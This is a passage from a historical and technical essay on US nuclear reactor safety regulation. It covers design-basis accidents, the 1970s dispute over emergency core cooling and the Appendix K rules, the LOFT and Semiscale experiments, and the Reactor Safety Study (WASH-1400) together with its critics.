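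Some of the assumptions were not pessimistic. The paper conceded that the total release into the building could in theory be up to six times larger than it assumed, and the release of long-lived material up to 99 times larger. Its method was also meant to produce distances "generally consistent with current siting practices", so agreement with those practices was weak evidence that the distances were safe. Even so, when the paper applied the method to 15 existing and proposed reactors, five fell short of at least one calculated distance. Con Edison's Indian Point reactor, north of New York City, had an exclusion distance of 0.30 miles, while the calculated distance was 0.48 miles.

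The larger weakness is that a margin protects only against errors in the quantities the analyst included. If the weather and leak-rate assumptions together overstated the dose by a factor of 100, a containment failure that increased the dose by a factor of 12,000 would still exceed that margin.

### The largest pipe and the single failure

Part 100 governed where a reactor could be built, while the main requirements for its design came from the General Design Criteria, which the AEC first drafted in 1965 and adopted in 1971. The criteria define a loss-of-coolant accident to include breaks up to the complete severing of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system, with water escaping from both ends. Designers must provide enough emergency cooling for a break of that size. Nobody had seen such a pipe break completely in a large plant, and DiNunno and colleagues had called a complete break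 "an extremely unlikely event". The AEC chose this case because no other single pipe break could drain the reactor faster.

The criteria also require important safety systems to work despite a single failure, meaning the failure of any one component and any other failures it causes. Suppose a plant needs one pump to flood the core after a pipe break. The designer has to assume that the pipe breaks, the plant loses outside power and one component fails, such as a diesel generator that doesn't start. The plant therefore needs a second pump with its own generator, piping and controls.

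The single-failure criterion substitutes for a reliability figure, but it does not specify how reliable each system must be. Two independent systems that each fail one time in ten satisfy it as well as two that each fail one time in a thousand, although the first pair is 10,000 times as likely to fail together.

The single-failure criterion also does not deal adequately with common-cause failures. Wellock describes a manufacturing defect that disabled the emergency shutdown relays at a West German reactor. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, used such cases to argue that a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine upset, such as a loss of the water supply to its steam system. He estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand attempts. Routine upsets happened about once a year at each plant, so a fleet of 1,000 reactors would average about one such failure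 a year. The criterion had not required plants to plan for this kind of failure.

### A melted core in an intact building

The AEC's maximum credible accident assumed that the core melted but the containment held. This was plausible for small reactors. The ACRS's 1966 warning came from its review of two much larger reactors, a General Electric design for Dresden in Illinois and a Westinghouse design for Indian Point. If a melted core of that size could breach the containment, the maximum credible accident could destroy the barrier that kept the calculated doses within the limits.

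Some members of the committee wanted stronger containments and a greater variety of independent safety systems. General Electric proposed making the emergency cooling so redundant that the core would not melt, and designing the containment on the assumption that the cooling would work. Robert Richards, one of its executives, criticized the AEC's "almost mystical belief that the containment provided protection". Clifford Beck of the AEC's regulatory staff replied that the company had overlooked the value of lines of defense that "differ in nature and in objective".

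Richards was right that a containment could not be assumed to survive an accident nobody had designed it for. But Beck also had a point, because General Electric's plan replaced two defenses with one, since a failure of the cooling would threaten the containment as well. His objection would have been stronger if the AEC had known how to build a containment that could hold a large melted core.

In October 1967, the Ergen task force settled on emergency cooling, which it expected to be reliable enough to make a melt so unlikely that designers need not plan for one. The AEC relaxed its containment requirements, though not as far as General Electric had wanted. Wellock shows that the AEC's 1965 draft design criteria required the containment to survive even a complete failure of emergency cooling, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" against such a failure. The 1967 draft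 also extended the single-failure criterion to electric power and to the systems that cool the core and the containment.

Relying on emergency cooling to keep fuel from melting had practical advantages. Engineers already knew how to build, duplicate and individually test the pumps, tanks and valves it required, but they knew too little about molten fuel to design a building that could contain it. Smaller reactors or remote sites would have avoided the problem, but utilities were ordering large plants, which they expected to produce cheaper electricity, and wanted them near their customers.

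The choice also reduced the incentive to learn more. The AEC shifted its research from molten cores to emergency cooling. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, considered studies of extreme accidents unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". The ACRS disagreed and, in a February 1968 letter quoted by the NRC, called for a "vigorous program" of research on large core melts and for work on ways to cope with them.

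Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that the argument for reactor safety had changed. While engineers could count on the containment, they could say that even the worst accident would not harm the public. Once they could no longer count on it, they had to say that a disaster was possible but too improbable to worry about.

The AEC kept the siting calculation even though the task force had found that a melted core could destroy the containment. Applicants still calculated doses from a melted core inside an intact containment. This made little sense as a description of an accident, but it remained useful as a standard load for testing a design. According to the NRC, engineers also used the same assumed release to design containment leak limits, sprays and control room shielding, among other things. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026)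 describes a 553-page revision of the licensing rules that the NRC proposed in July 2026. The siting rule in force at the time still referred applicants to the 1962 calculation.

### What a bounding accident leaves out

Deterministic analysis deserved its place in licensing. It does not require a record of failures, and the nuclear industry had little of one. It gives different applicants the same test, and an outsider with the published assumptions can repeat the calculations and find mistakes, which nobody could do with an assurance that an accident was "exceedingly" unlikely. Working through a list of possible accidents also led designers to safeguards they might otherwise have missed.

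The main weakness of the design-basis approach is its assumption that a plant able to survive the worst credible accident can survive all lesser ones. Accidents differ in kind as well as severity. When a large pipe breaks, the reactor loses pressure rapidly and emergency water can pour in quickly, mostly under automatic control. A small leak can leave the pressure high for hours, so the plant needs different pumps, and the operators have time to misread their instruments and make things worse. General Electric warned in the 1960s that the AEC's assumed accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones.

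The NRC describes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as a small loss of coolant whose consequences a large pipe break "should have bounded". The operators misunderstood what was happening, and about half the fuel melted. An inquiry led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin concluded in 1980 that reviewing plants against a fixed set of design-basis accidents was no longer enough. Assuming an even larger pipe break would not have helped, because the analysis had left out how operators would respond to a small one.

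Even for the large break, a reviewer could check that the applicant's calculation followed the rules, but not whether emergency water would actually reach an overheated core in time. In 1967, when the AEC made emergency cooling its main protection against a core melt, nobody had tested it in a full-size reactor.

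## Experiments and computer models: the dispute over emergency cooling

A full-scale test of emergency cooling would have required an owner willing to wreck a large nuclear plant. The test would have involved running the plant until its fuel was highly radioactive, breaking the largest pipe and seeing whether the emergency water arrived in time. The AEC relied instead on computer programs, which engineers call codes, and on smaller experiments to check them.

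A code divides the vessel, pipes and core into segments and calculates, in steps of a fraction of a second, how much water, steam and heat moves between them. It uses well-established laws, such as the conservation of energy, but also formulas for messier processes, such as how fast a hot rod loses heat to a mixture of steam and droplets. Engineers get these formulas by fitting curves to experiments. A formula that fits one experiment may be badly wrong at another pressure or in a larger vessel.

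For a large pipe break, the codes had to model three stages. During the blowdown, which lasts less than a minute, the high-pressure water flashes to steam and rushes out of the break. Emergency water then refills the bottom of the vessel. Finally, it rises through the core and cools the rods, which have been heating up.

### Reactors destroyed on purpose

Engineers had already destroyed small reactors deliberately. In July 1954 a team from Argonne National Laboratory blew up BORAX-I, a water-cooled reactor in the Idaho desert, by ejecting a control rod from its core. The SPERT program studied similar power surges at the same site and wrecked a core in 1962. According to Idaho National Laboratory, SPERT proved that losing the water would readily stop the chain reaction. This was reassuring about runaway power, but not about decay heat, which continues after the chain reaction stops and is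 the danger in a loss-of-coolant accident.

The AEC planned a closer imitation, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), with a reactor designed to produce 50 megawatts of heat. Walker (1992) recounts in *Containing the Atom*, a history of AEC regulation, that the LOFT contractor expected pipe-break tests with a nuclear core in place to start in May 1971. In 1967 the AEC changed the test's purpose from observing a core lose its coolant to testing emergency cooling, and the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. Poor management and strict quality standards caused further delays. The AEC also cut its spending on water-reactor safety research from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million, while giving priority to breeder reactors.

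Budget officials asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing reactors it had already judged safe. The AEC replied that it had mostly issued construction permits and still had to resolve many questions before the plants could operate. Manufacturers thought their designs were safe enough without the research, while the ACRS wanted more research and wanted it sooner.

### Semiscale

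While LOFT was under construction, researchers in Idaho used a much smaller rig called Semiscale to test the codes. Its core was heated by electricity instead of nuclear fuel and was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a commercial reactor. It had one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four.

In November and December 1970 the researchers ran four tests of emergency cooling. They heated the core, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept that water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break. The contractor's preliminary analysis found "little or no cooling" by the emergency water, a result nobody had expected.

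Semiscale differed from a power plant in ways that could have caused the failure. It had only one loop, so the emergency water could more easily bypass the core and escape. It was also smaller. If engineers shrink a vessel to a tenth of its size in every dimension, its volume falls to a thousandth but its wall area only to a hundredth. Each gallon of water then touches ten times as much hot metal, so more of it boils, and the steam obstructs the incoming water. Designers can correct one such distortion, but doing so often introduces another. In a shorter core, for example, water has less distance to climb, but a fuel rod of normal thickness still heats up at its normal rate.

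The AEC was therefore right that Semiscale did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant, though by the same reasoning a success would not have shown that it would work. But the codes could not predict what happened in a simple rig, which gave less reason to trust them for a large reactor, where no experiment could correct them. One of the scientists told a reporter that he was fairly sure the core could be flooded, but "our difficulty is that we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

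Oak Ridge National Laboratory found in experiments that the cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F, although manufacturers maintained that it would not fail below 2,700°F. The laboratory also found that the cladding tubes might swell by more than 100 percent, while industry tests had suggested a maximum of 60 percent. Swollen tubes could block the channels that the cooling water had to pass through.

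The AEC tried to keep these results quiet while a task force studied them, but the *Washington Post* reported the Semiscale tests in May 1971. In June the AEC issued interim rules without waiting for the task force to finish. Applicants had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F. To account for the Semiscale results, every applicant also had to assume that all the emergency water injected during the blowdown, a quarter to a third of the supply, would be lost.

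The Union of Concerned Scientists responded that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in an accident and called for a halt to new operating licenses. In December 1971 the licensing board for Indian Point 2 said it lacked enough information to grant a license. By then the AEC had announced a national hearing to decide the permanent rules.

### The hearings of 1972–1973

The hearings opened in January 1972 and ran, with breaks, until July 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) counted 122 days of hearings and more than 22,000 pages of transcript by April 1973. The participants included the four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities and a coalition of critics called the Consolidated National Intervenors. The coalition had more than 50 of those days to question other participants' witnesses.

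The staff called thirteen witnesses, including five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the company that ran the Idaho experiments. Some of the laboratory witnesses disagreed with the staff's technical views, at least at first. The staff also made available the views of two of its own members, one of them Morris Rosen, who largely rejected its original position. Meeting notes in the NRC's files record a Dr. Rosen saying that the more people learned about emergency cooling, the worse things appeared.

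Press reports alleged that the AEC had harassed employees who argued for stricter standards and had stopped research that cast doubt on emergency cooling. *No Undue Risk*, an official Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, leaves open whether the AEC interfered with the research, but acknowledges that safety studies had to compete for money with more popular development programs and that the staff lacked important information as a result.

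The AEC did not allow participants to argue about what might cause a loss-of-coolant accident or how likely one was. The staff defended this restriction by saying that the rule assumed the accident had already happened. The restriction kept the hearing from growing even larger, but it also meant that the 22,000 pages of testimony could not establish whether a large pipe break was the accident that most deserved attention.

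Before the AEC announced its decision, Ralph Nader and others petitioned it to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, arguing that the interim rules did not assure that emergency cooling would work. The AEC refused, answering that the law required reasonable assurance and that it did not claim assurance "as an absolute". The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), published in the Environmental Law Reporter. The court reasoned that if adverse testimony alone could force a shutdown, the agency could never consider stricter rules without risking the shutdown of existing plants.

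### The limits and their purposes

The AEC announced the permanent rule in December 1973. Section 50.46 of its regulations set the limits that a plant's emergency cooling had to meet, and Appendix K specified how applicants were to do the calculation.

| Calculated quantity | Limit | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the hottest cladding | 2,200°F | To keep the metal from becoming brittle and reacting rapidly with steam |
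| Oxidation at the worst spot | 17 percent of the cladding's thickness | To leave enough tough metal for the tube to hold together |
| Hydrogen produced | 1 percent of what all the cladding around the fuel could produce | To limit the gas that could burn or explode |

The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must continue for as long as decay heat requires.

The temperature limit is more than 1,000°F below the melting point of the cladding because the cladding can fail long before it melts. Hot zirconium absorbs oxygen from steam. Its surface turns to oxide, the metal just beneath becomes brittle, and only the middle layer stays tough. When emergency water reaches the cladding, the sudden cooling can shatter it if too little tough metal is left. The fragments could then block the flow of water.

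To find out how much oxidation made the tubes too brittle, researchers at Oak Ridge heated tubes in steam, cut them into rings and crushed the rings. At temperatures up to 2,200°F, the thickness of the tough middle layer that remained was a good guide to whether a ring would bend or break. Six samples that had spent two minutes at 2,400°F broke without bending, although about two-thirds of their thickness still looked like tough metal. At that temperature, the middle layer could absorb enough oxygen to become brittle too. This was the staff's main reason for lowering the limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

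Manufacturers objected that heated cladding tubes had survived when experimenters plunged them into water. The commissioners replied that they found those tests "reassuring", but that relying on them would mean assuming a detailed knowledge of what happens in the core that nobody had (quoted in Hache and Chung, 2001, *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*). Swelling rods might push against each other, for example, or the grids that hold them might pull on them as they cooled. The commissioners preferred to require cladding that could still bend, since it would be more likely to survive stresses that engineers had failed to calculate.

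This was a sensible way to deal with unknown forces, but the limit depended on the samples Oak Ridge had tested. Later experiments on unused cladding supported the 17 percent figure. But Hache and Chung report that cladding containing more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen can become brittle with less than 17 percent oxidation. Some kinds of cladding absorb that much during long use in a reactor, and a burst tube can absorb it during the accident. In 1973, regulators apparently did not appreciate the importance of hydrogen.

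### Pessimism by rule

Appendix K specified the pessimistic assumptions applicants had to make. The clearest example is decay heat. The staff reviewed the available measurements and calculations and concluded that the best estimate could be wrong by about 15 percent. A proposed American Nuclear Society standard listed an uncertainty of 20 percent, so the staff required applicants to use the standard's values and add 20 percent. If a plant's core actually gives off 60 megawatts one hour after shutdown, the calculation must assume 72. The emergency system must then be able to replace about 32 kilograms of boiled-off water per second instead of 27.

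The critics argued that even the 20 percent allowance for decay heat was too low. They cited a doctoral thesis by T. R. England, whose calculations suggested that decay heat could be 30 percent higher than expected. The staff replied that the thesis assumed fuel that had spent far longer in the reactor than normal. When the staff applied England's results to realistic fuel, the heat stayed within the allowance. A separate analysis, which corrected errors in England's code, agreed to within a few percent. The hearing worked well on this point because both sides could calculate decay heat and compare their results with measurements.

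Appendix K added other pessimistic assumptions. Calculations had to assume that the reactor had been running forever, which maximized the decay heat in its fuel. They still had to include the single failure and the loss of outside power from the General Design Criteria. They also had to use the Baker-Just equation for the reaction between cladding and steam, which predicted about twice as much oxidation at 2,300°F as experiments showed on average. Even the hottest rod had to meet the limits. In one manufacturer's example, that rod reached about 2,200°F, while almost 80 percent of the others never exceeded 1,900°F.

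Nobody could say how much safety margin these assumptions provided in total. The critics asked whether plausible changes to the inputs could push an acceptable result over the limit. The staff said the question had no meaningful answer until someone made a realistic calculation and worked out its uncertainty. They were right about the statistics, but they were also conceding that the AEC did not know the size of its margin. The AEC knew that many of its assumptions were individually unfavorable and judged that this was enough.

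The assumptions also depended on one another. The 17 percent limit came from comparing test results with oxidation calculated by the Baker-Just equation. Hache and Chung point out that with a more accurate equation, the same tests would have produced a lower limit. Improving the equation but keeping the 17 percent limit would therefore have made the rule less protective.

Because of the new rule, some manufacturers substantially redesigned their fuel, and one utility closed an older plant rather than pay for the changes.

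### LOFT

LOFT tested emergency cooling with a nuclear core in December 1978, more than seven years late. Its reactor had about one-sixtieth the power of a large commercial one, and its core was 5.5 feet tall instead of 12. One working loop represented the three unbroken loops of a four-loop plant, and a second loop contained the simulated break.

In the first test, at about half power, operators opened valves to simulate a complete break in a main coolant pipe. The hottest cladding reached about 960°F. In a second test in May 1979, at about three-quarters power, it reached roughly 1,190°F. Both temperatures were lower than the codes had predicted, because the codes had missed that water would surge back through the core within seconds and cool the rods during the blowdown. In a 1982 test, researchers disconnected the pumps from their flywheels to prevent this early cooling, and the cladding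 reached about 1,480°F, roughly 700°F below the limit.

These results were good evidence that Appendix K overstated the temperatures after a large break, but weaker evidence that engineers understood the accident, because the codes had been wrong again, this time in the safe direction. Some researchers also suspected that the temperature sensors attached to the outside of the rods had helped cool them.

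LOFT was also much smaller than a power plant, so it could not settle the scaling problem by itself. It was mainly useful as a second size at which to test the codes. A code that predicts experiments at several sizes, without adjustment for each, can be trusted more at full size. In the 1980s German engineers built the Upper Plenum Test Facility, a full-scale reactor vessel without a nuclear core, and injected steam and water into it. Emergency water ran down the side of the vessel away from the break even while steam was carrying water out on the other side. The small rigs had been too narrow to show this pattern, and had exaggerated how much water would be lost.

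### Realistic models with stated uncertainty

In 1988 the NRC amended section 50.46 so that applicants could either keep using Appendix K or calculate the accident as realistically as possible. Those who chose the realistic calculation had to estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. In guidance the following year, the NRC accepted 95 percent as high enough. Owners had good reason to switch, because a lower calculated temperature could justify running a plant at higher power, using part of the margin that the LOFT experiments had revealed.

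Applicants commonly aim for "95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence". An engineer lists the uncertain inputs, such as decay heat and the rate at which water leaves the break, and gives each a range of likely values. The computer repeatedly simulates the accident, each time picking a random value for every input and recording the highest cladding temperature. The engineer uses these results to estimate a temperature that at least 95 percent of all such runs would stay below, which is the 95 percent probability. Because the estimate comes from a limited sample of runs, it also needs a confidence level, here 95 percent.

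Fifty-nine runs are enough to check one quantity, such as temperature. Each run has a 95 percent chance of staying below the temperature that only the hottest 5 percent of all possible runs would exceed. The chance that all 59 stay below it is 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 4.8 percent. The engineer can therefore be just over 95 percent confident that the hottest of the 59 runs is at or above that temperature. The calculation passes if the hottest run is below 2,200°F.

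The result applies only to the assumed accident. It does not mean that the plant is 95 percent safe, or that one pipe break in twenty would melt the core. It is also only as reliable as the code and the ranges the engineer chose. If someone had run the codes of 1970 thousands of times with different inputs, the output could have looked very precise and still failed to predict what happened in Semiscale.

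The 1973 limits have stayed in place even though the knowledge behind them is outdated. In 2016 NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft rule that would have lowered the permitted oxidation as cladding absorbed more hydrogen. A decade later, *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, examined how section 50.46 applied to new uses of fuel. Companies want to leave fuel in reactors longer and to raise its content of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, to about 10 percent. After long use, the pellets can crumble during a loss-of-coolant accident and spill out of a burst tube, a problem that crushing rings of unused cladding could not have revealed.

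### Small leaks and operators

The rule required applicants to analyze breaks of every size, but the hearings and the main experiments concentrated on the largest. The Atomic Energy Commission staff recognized in 1973 that a sudden large break was highly improbable, while small leaks and breaks were not especially rare. According to a Semiscale report held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, researchers turned to small breaks after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. LOFT and Semiscale then also tested small breaks.

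Even a perfect computer code for small breaks would have needed the operators' actions as an input. The staff had written in 1973 that the pumps operators started and the valves they opened or closed "would determine the course of events". Yet Appendix K, which added 20 percent to decay heat, included no similar margin for operators' mistakes. Experimenters could measure how fast water cooled a hot rod, but they had no comparable measurement of how a tired crew would respond to confusing alarms.

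LOFT therefore strengthened the case that emergency cooling would work after a large pipe break if the equipment ran as designed. It could not show how often the equipment would fail to run, or how often people would shut it off. The AEC had already commissioned a study to estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents.

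## Probabilistic risk assessment: the Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The AEC began that study in the summer of 1972. No core had melted at a large commercial plant, so its engineers counted smaller failures that happened every year, such as pumps failing to start, valves sticking and operators turning the wrong switch. A core melt would require several such failures together, so engineers could in principle calculate its frequency from the frequencies of those failures. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

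### Earlier attempts

General Electric had tried something similar in 1953, when it ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the company's statistics director proposed to treat a disaster as a "chain of events" made up of small malfunctions and mistakes. His staff would estimate the probability of each link and combine the estimates. Within eight months the company realized that it could not produce realistic numbers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and its failure records did not suit the calculation. The statisticians and engineers also knew little about each other's fields.

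In the 1960s nuclear engineers borrowed a better tool, the fault tree, from the Minuteman missile program. But Stephen Hanauer, a leading technical adviser on the AEC's regulatory staff, wrote that he and his colleagues doubted that anyone had adequate failure data.

Congress still wanted a numerical estimate of reactor risk. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) traces the Reactor Safety Study to a letter from Senator John Pastore, who asked the AEC for a probabilistic evaluation of reactor safety during the dispute over emergency cooling. The AEC's first reply did not contain one. Congress also had to decide whether to extend the law that limited the industry's liability for accidents.

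The AEC chose Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the study. Saul Levine of the AEC managed it from day to day. Some 60 people worked on it for three years at a cost of about $4 million. The NRC inherited the project and published the *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. Engineers know it by its report number, WASH-1400, or as the Rasmussen report.

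### From a broken part to a melted core

An analyst begins by listing the events that could start an accident, called initiating events. Rasmussen's team sorted them into loss-of-coolant accidents and transients. A transient is an event, such as a loss of power from the grid, that requires the reactor to shut down even though its pipes are intact.

For each initiating event, the analyst draws an event tree. The tree branches at every safety system the plant would need, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends with either a safe plant or a damaged core. The probability at each branch must reflect what has already happened on that path. For example, if the accident began with the loss of the grid, a pump that runs on grid power will not work.

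To find the probability that a system fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backward from the failure to its possible causes. If water can flow through either of two parallel valves, the flow stops only when both close. The two closures are joined by an "and" gate, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided that they are independent. A pump stops if its motor burns out or its power supply fails. Those causes are joined by an "or" gate, and the analyst can add their probabilities if both are small.

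The bottom level of the tree contains failure rates for individual parts and estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. Reactors had not run long enough to supply all of these figures, so Rasmussen's team also used records of similar equipment in other industries, which gave them far more data. But a valve's record in an ordinary factory may be a poor guide to how it performs in the hot, radioactive steam of a reactor accident.

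The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each later failure on the path, then adds up all the sequences that damage the core:

Core damage frequency = sum over all sequences of (initiating frequency × probability of the failures that follow)

Engineers call an assessment that stops here a Level 1 PRA. A Level 2 PRA continues to the containment and estimates how much radioactive material escapes. For this step, Rasmussen's team sorted accidents into the release categories listed in the NRC's *Releases from Containment* (1975), nine for one type of reactor and five for the other. The categories range from a steam explosion that breaks open the containment to a pipe break in which the core never melts.

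A Level 3 PRA estimates the harm to the public. Rasmussen's team used census data and weather records from reactor sites to calculate the health effects of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population.

### One sequence with two pumps

Suppose a small pipe break happens once in 1,000 reactor-years. The plant has two identical emergency pumps, and either can keep the core covered. Each fails 10 times in 1,000 when needed: four because it does not start, three because a valve sticks and three because it is out for maintenance. If both fail, the operators can still lower the pressure and use a different set of pumps, but they fail to do so one time in ten. These numbers are illustrative.

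If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. The sequence then damages the core once in 100 million reactor-years.

Now suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a design flaw or a technician who sets both controls wrongly. This common-cause failure happens one time in 1,000. Each pump can also fail on its own, with a probability of 0.009, so the chance of losing both is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108.

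| Quantity | Independent pumps | One failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| Small break, per reactor-year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both pumps fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Operators fail to use the other pumps | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Core damage from this sequence, per reactor-year | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 9 million |

The estimate rises almost elevenfold, although each pump is as reliable as before. More than nine-tenths of the new figure comes from the shared cause, the input the analyst probably knows least about. A plant may test a pump hundreds of times and get a good estimate of how often it fails, but see both pumps fail together only once or never.

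Operators can add another dependence. If they shut off the first pumps because they misread the water level, they are unlikely to see any need for the others. If this raises the operators' chance of failing from one in ten to one in two, the sequence happens about once in 2 million reactor-years, more than 50 times as often as in the first calculation.

### What Rasmussen's team found

The team studied two plants in detail. Surry, in Virginia, has pressurized-water reactors, which keep the water in the core from boiling and make steam in a separate circuit. Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, has boiling-water reactors, which send steam from the core directly to the turbine. The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. This was a median, so they thought the true figure was equally likely to be higher or lower. They put the uncertainty at a factor of five either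 way, from once in 100,000 reactor-years to once in 4,000. A fleet of 100 reactors, which they expected by about 1980, would have one chance in 200 of a core melt each year.

The study separated the chance of a core melt from the chance of a public disaster. Since 1966, regulators had feared that a melted core would breach the containment. Rasmussen's team agreed that it eventually would, but thought it would usually melt through the floor, and that the soil would trap almost everything except the gases. They expected the most likely core melt to kill nobody outside the plant. They estimated the chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people at one in 100 million per reactor-year. The worst case they reported was 3,300 early deaths, with a chance of about one in a billion.

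The study's most useful finding was that small breaks and transients contributed much more to the chance of a core melt than the large pipe break on which the AEC had concentrated its rules, its experiments and 18 months of hearings. Emergency cooling could fail after a large or a small break, but the team estimated that the smallest class of break would happen about once in 1,000 reactor-years and the largest about once in 10,000.

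The team also found specific weaknesses. A problem with check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction, contributed most to the estimated chance of a core melt in the pressurized-water reactor. The team did not need an accurate estimate of the total risk to find this problem, which had been remedied in the affected reactors by 1978.

### Meteorites

The executive summary, which far more people read than the technical volumes, emphasized comparisons with other dangers. It put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at one in a million per year, the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill as many people in an American city. It estimated that fires, explosions, plane crashes and other accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. The NRC repeated this figure in its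 press release, and its chairman called the report "soundly based and impressive".

The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. A reactor accident would also cause cancers over several decades. For an accident with a likelihood of one in a million per reactor-year, another table in the summary gave 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 over 30 years. By the team's figures, an accident of that likelihood would cause fewer than ten early deaths. The summary stated in a footnote that its charts left out later deaths. It also argued, perhaps correctly, that doctors would have trouble detecting the extra cancers among the ordinary ones, but the extra cancers would occur whether or not doctors could detect them.

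The meteorite comparison also involved two calculated risks, since neither a reactor accident nor a meteorite had ever killed 1,000 people in an American city. But the summary could draw on actual disasters for hurricanes and fires.

### The critics

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had already challenged the AEC over emergency cooling, published a book-length review of the study in 1977. *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* disputed the use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. One of its complaints concerned quality assurance, the checks meant to ensure that workers build and install equipment as designed. Failure rates from well-made equipment do not apply to a plant with a bad batch of parts. Opponents of nuclear power could also cite NASA, which had adopted fault trees in the 1960s and then begun to back away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain.

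Representative Morris Udall, whose committee oversaw the NRC, also had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had taken no part in the argument. Its report appeared in September 1978.

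The committee's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely and more quickly. The committee judged that the study had made the discussion of reactor safety more rational and gave the most complete picture available of accident probabilities. It also complained that the NRC had not acted on the study's main lesson, because neither the agency's research nor its regulation gave enough attention to small breaks, transients and human error.

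They mainly criticized the study for having "greatly understated" its uncertainty. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that an error range of a factor of five was too narrow. In the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, the interviewer asked Lewis whether the findings might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were, and he replied, "That's exactly right."

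The error range also affects the best estimate. Suppose the factor of five covers 90 percent of the likely values, and that they follow a log-normal distribution, the lopsided bell curve that Rasmussen's team generally used. The average frequency is then about 1.6 times the median, or one core melt in 12,000 reactor-years. If the true uncertainty is a factor of 30 in either direction and the median is the same, the average is more than eight times the median, or about one in 2,400. The average determines how many accidents to expect, so a team that understates its uncertainty may also understate that number.

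### Three control rods

The clearest example of poor treatment of common causes was the team's calculation of the probability that three neighboring control rods in the boiling-water reactor would all fail to enter the core. Tests showed that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts, but if one failure in 100 had a cause that affected all three, they would all fail once in a million.

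The team had no good evidence for choosing between these figures, so they multiplied them and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurd because it rested on the assumption that common causes did not exist, and nothing justified treating the two figures as equally far from the truth. The ordinary average of the two is about one in two million, 500 times higher. When the choice of average changes the answer that much, a single number is not very informative. The committee preferred to state upper and lower bounds and carry them through the rest of the calculation.

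Operating experience provided a better estimate for the shutdown system as a whole. NRC staff knew of one test, at an American-designed reactor in Germany, that had found the system inoperable, and they counted 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. If plants test the system monthly, a failure goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The chance that the system will fail when needed is therefore about 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000, which is four to five times the study's estimate. One failure is weak evidence, but an estimate based on operating experience accounts for common causes of failure, including those that no analyst has thought of.

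### Fires, other plants and medical care

The study treated fires and earthquakes as negligible contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues were not convinced. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. Fires are also hard to fit into an event tree. A branch can represent whether a fire starts, but the fire's effects depend on where it burns, how large it grows and how soon someone puts it out. Even a valve doesn't always fit a two-way branch, because it can leak instead of being fully open or closed.

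The committee also objected that the team had applied the results for two plants to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. Peach Bottom had equipment that automatically stopped certain pumps if the reactor failed to shut down, which cut the estimated chance of a core melt from that kind of accident by a factor of ten. Many other plants did not have this equipment in 1975.

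The estimates of harm depended on further assumptions. The team assumed that hospitals around the country would give careful supportive treatment to people with high radiation doses. With only minimal treatment, about three times as many would die. Lewis and colleagues thought the country would probably mobilize its hospitals but noted that nobody had planned properly for this. The team also assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers. If it instead multiplies a person's ordinary cancer risk, which grows with age, the number of cancer deaths would be 1.5 to 4 times as high.

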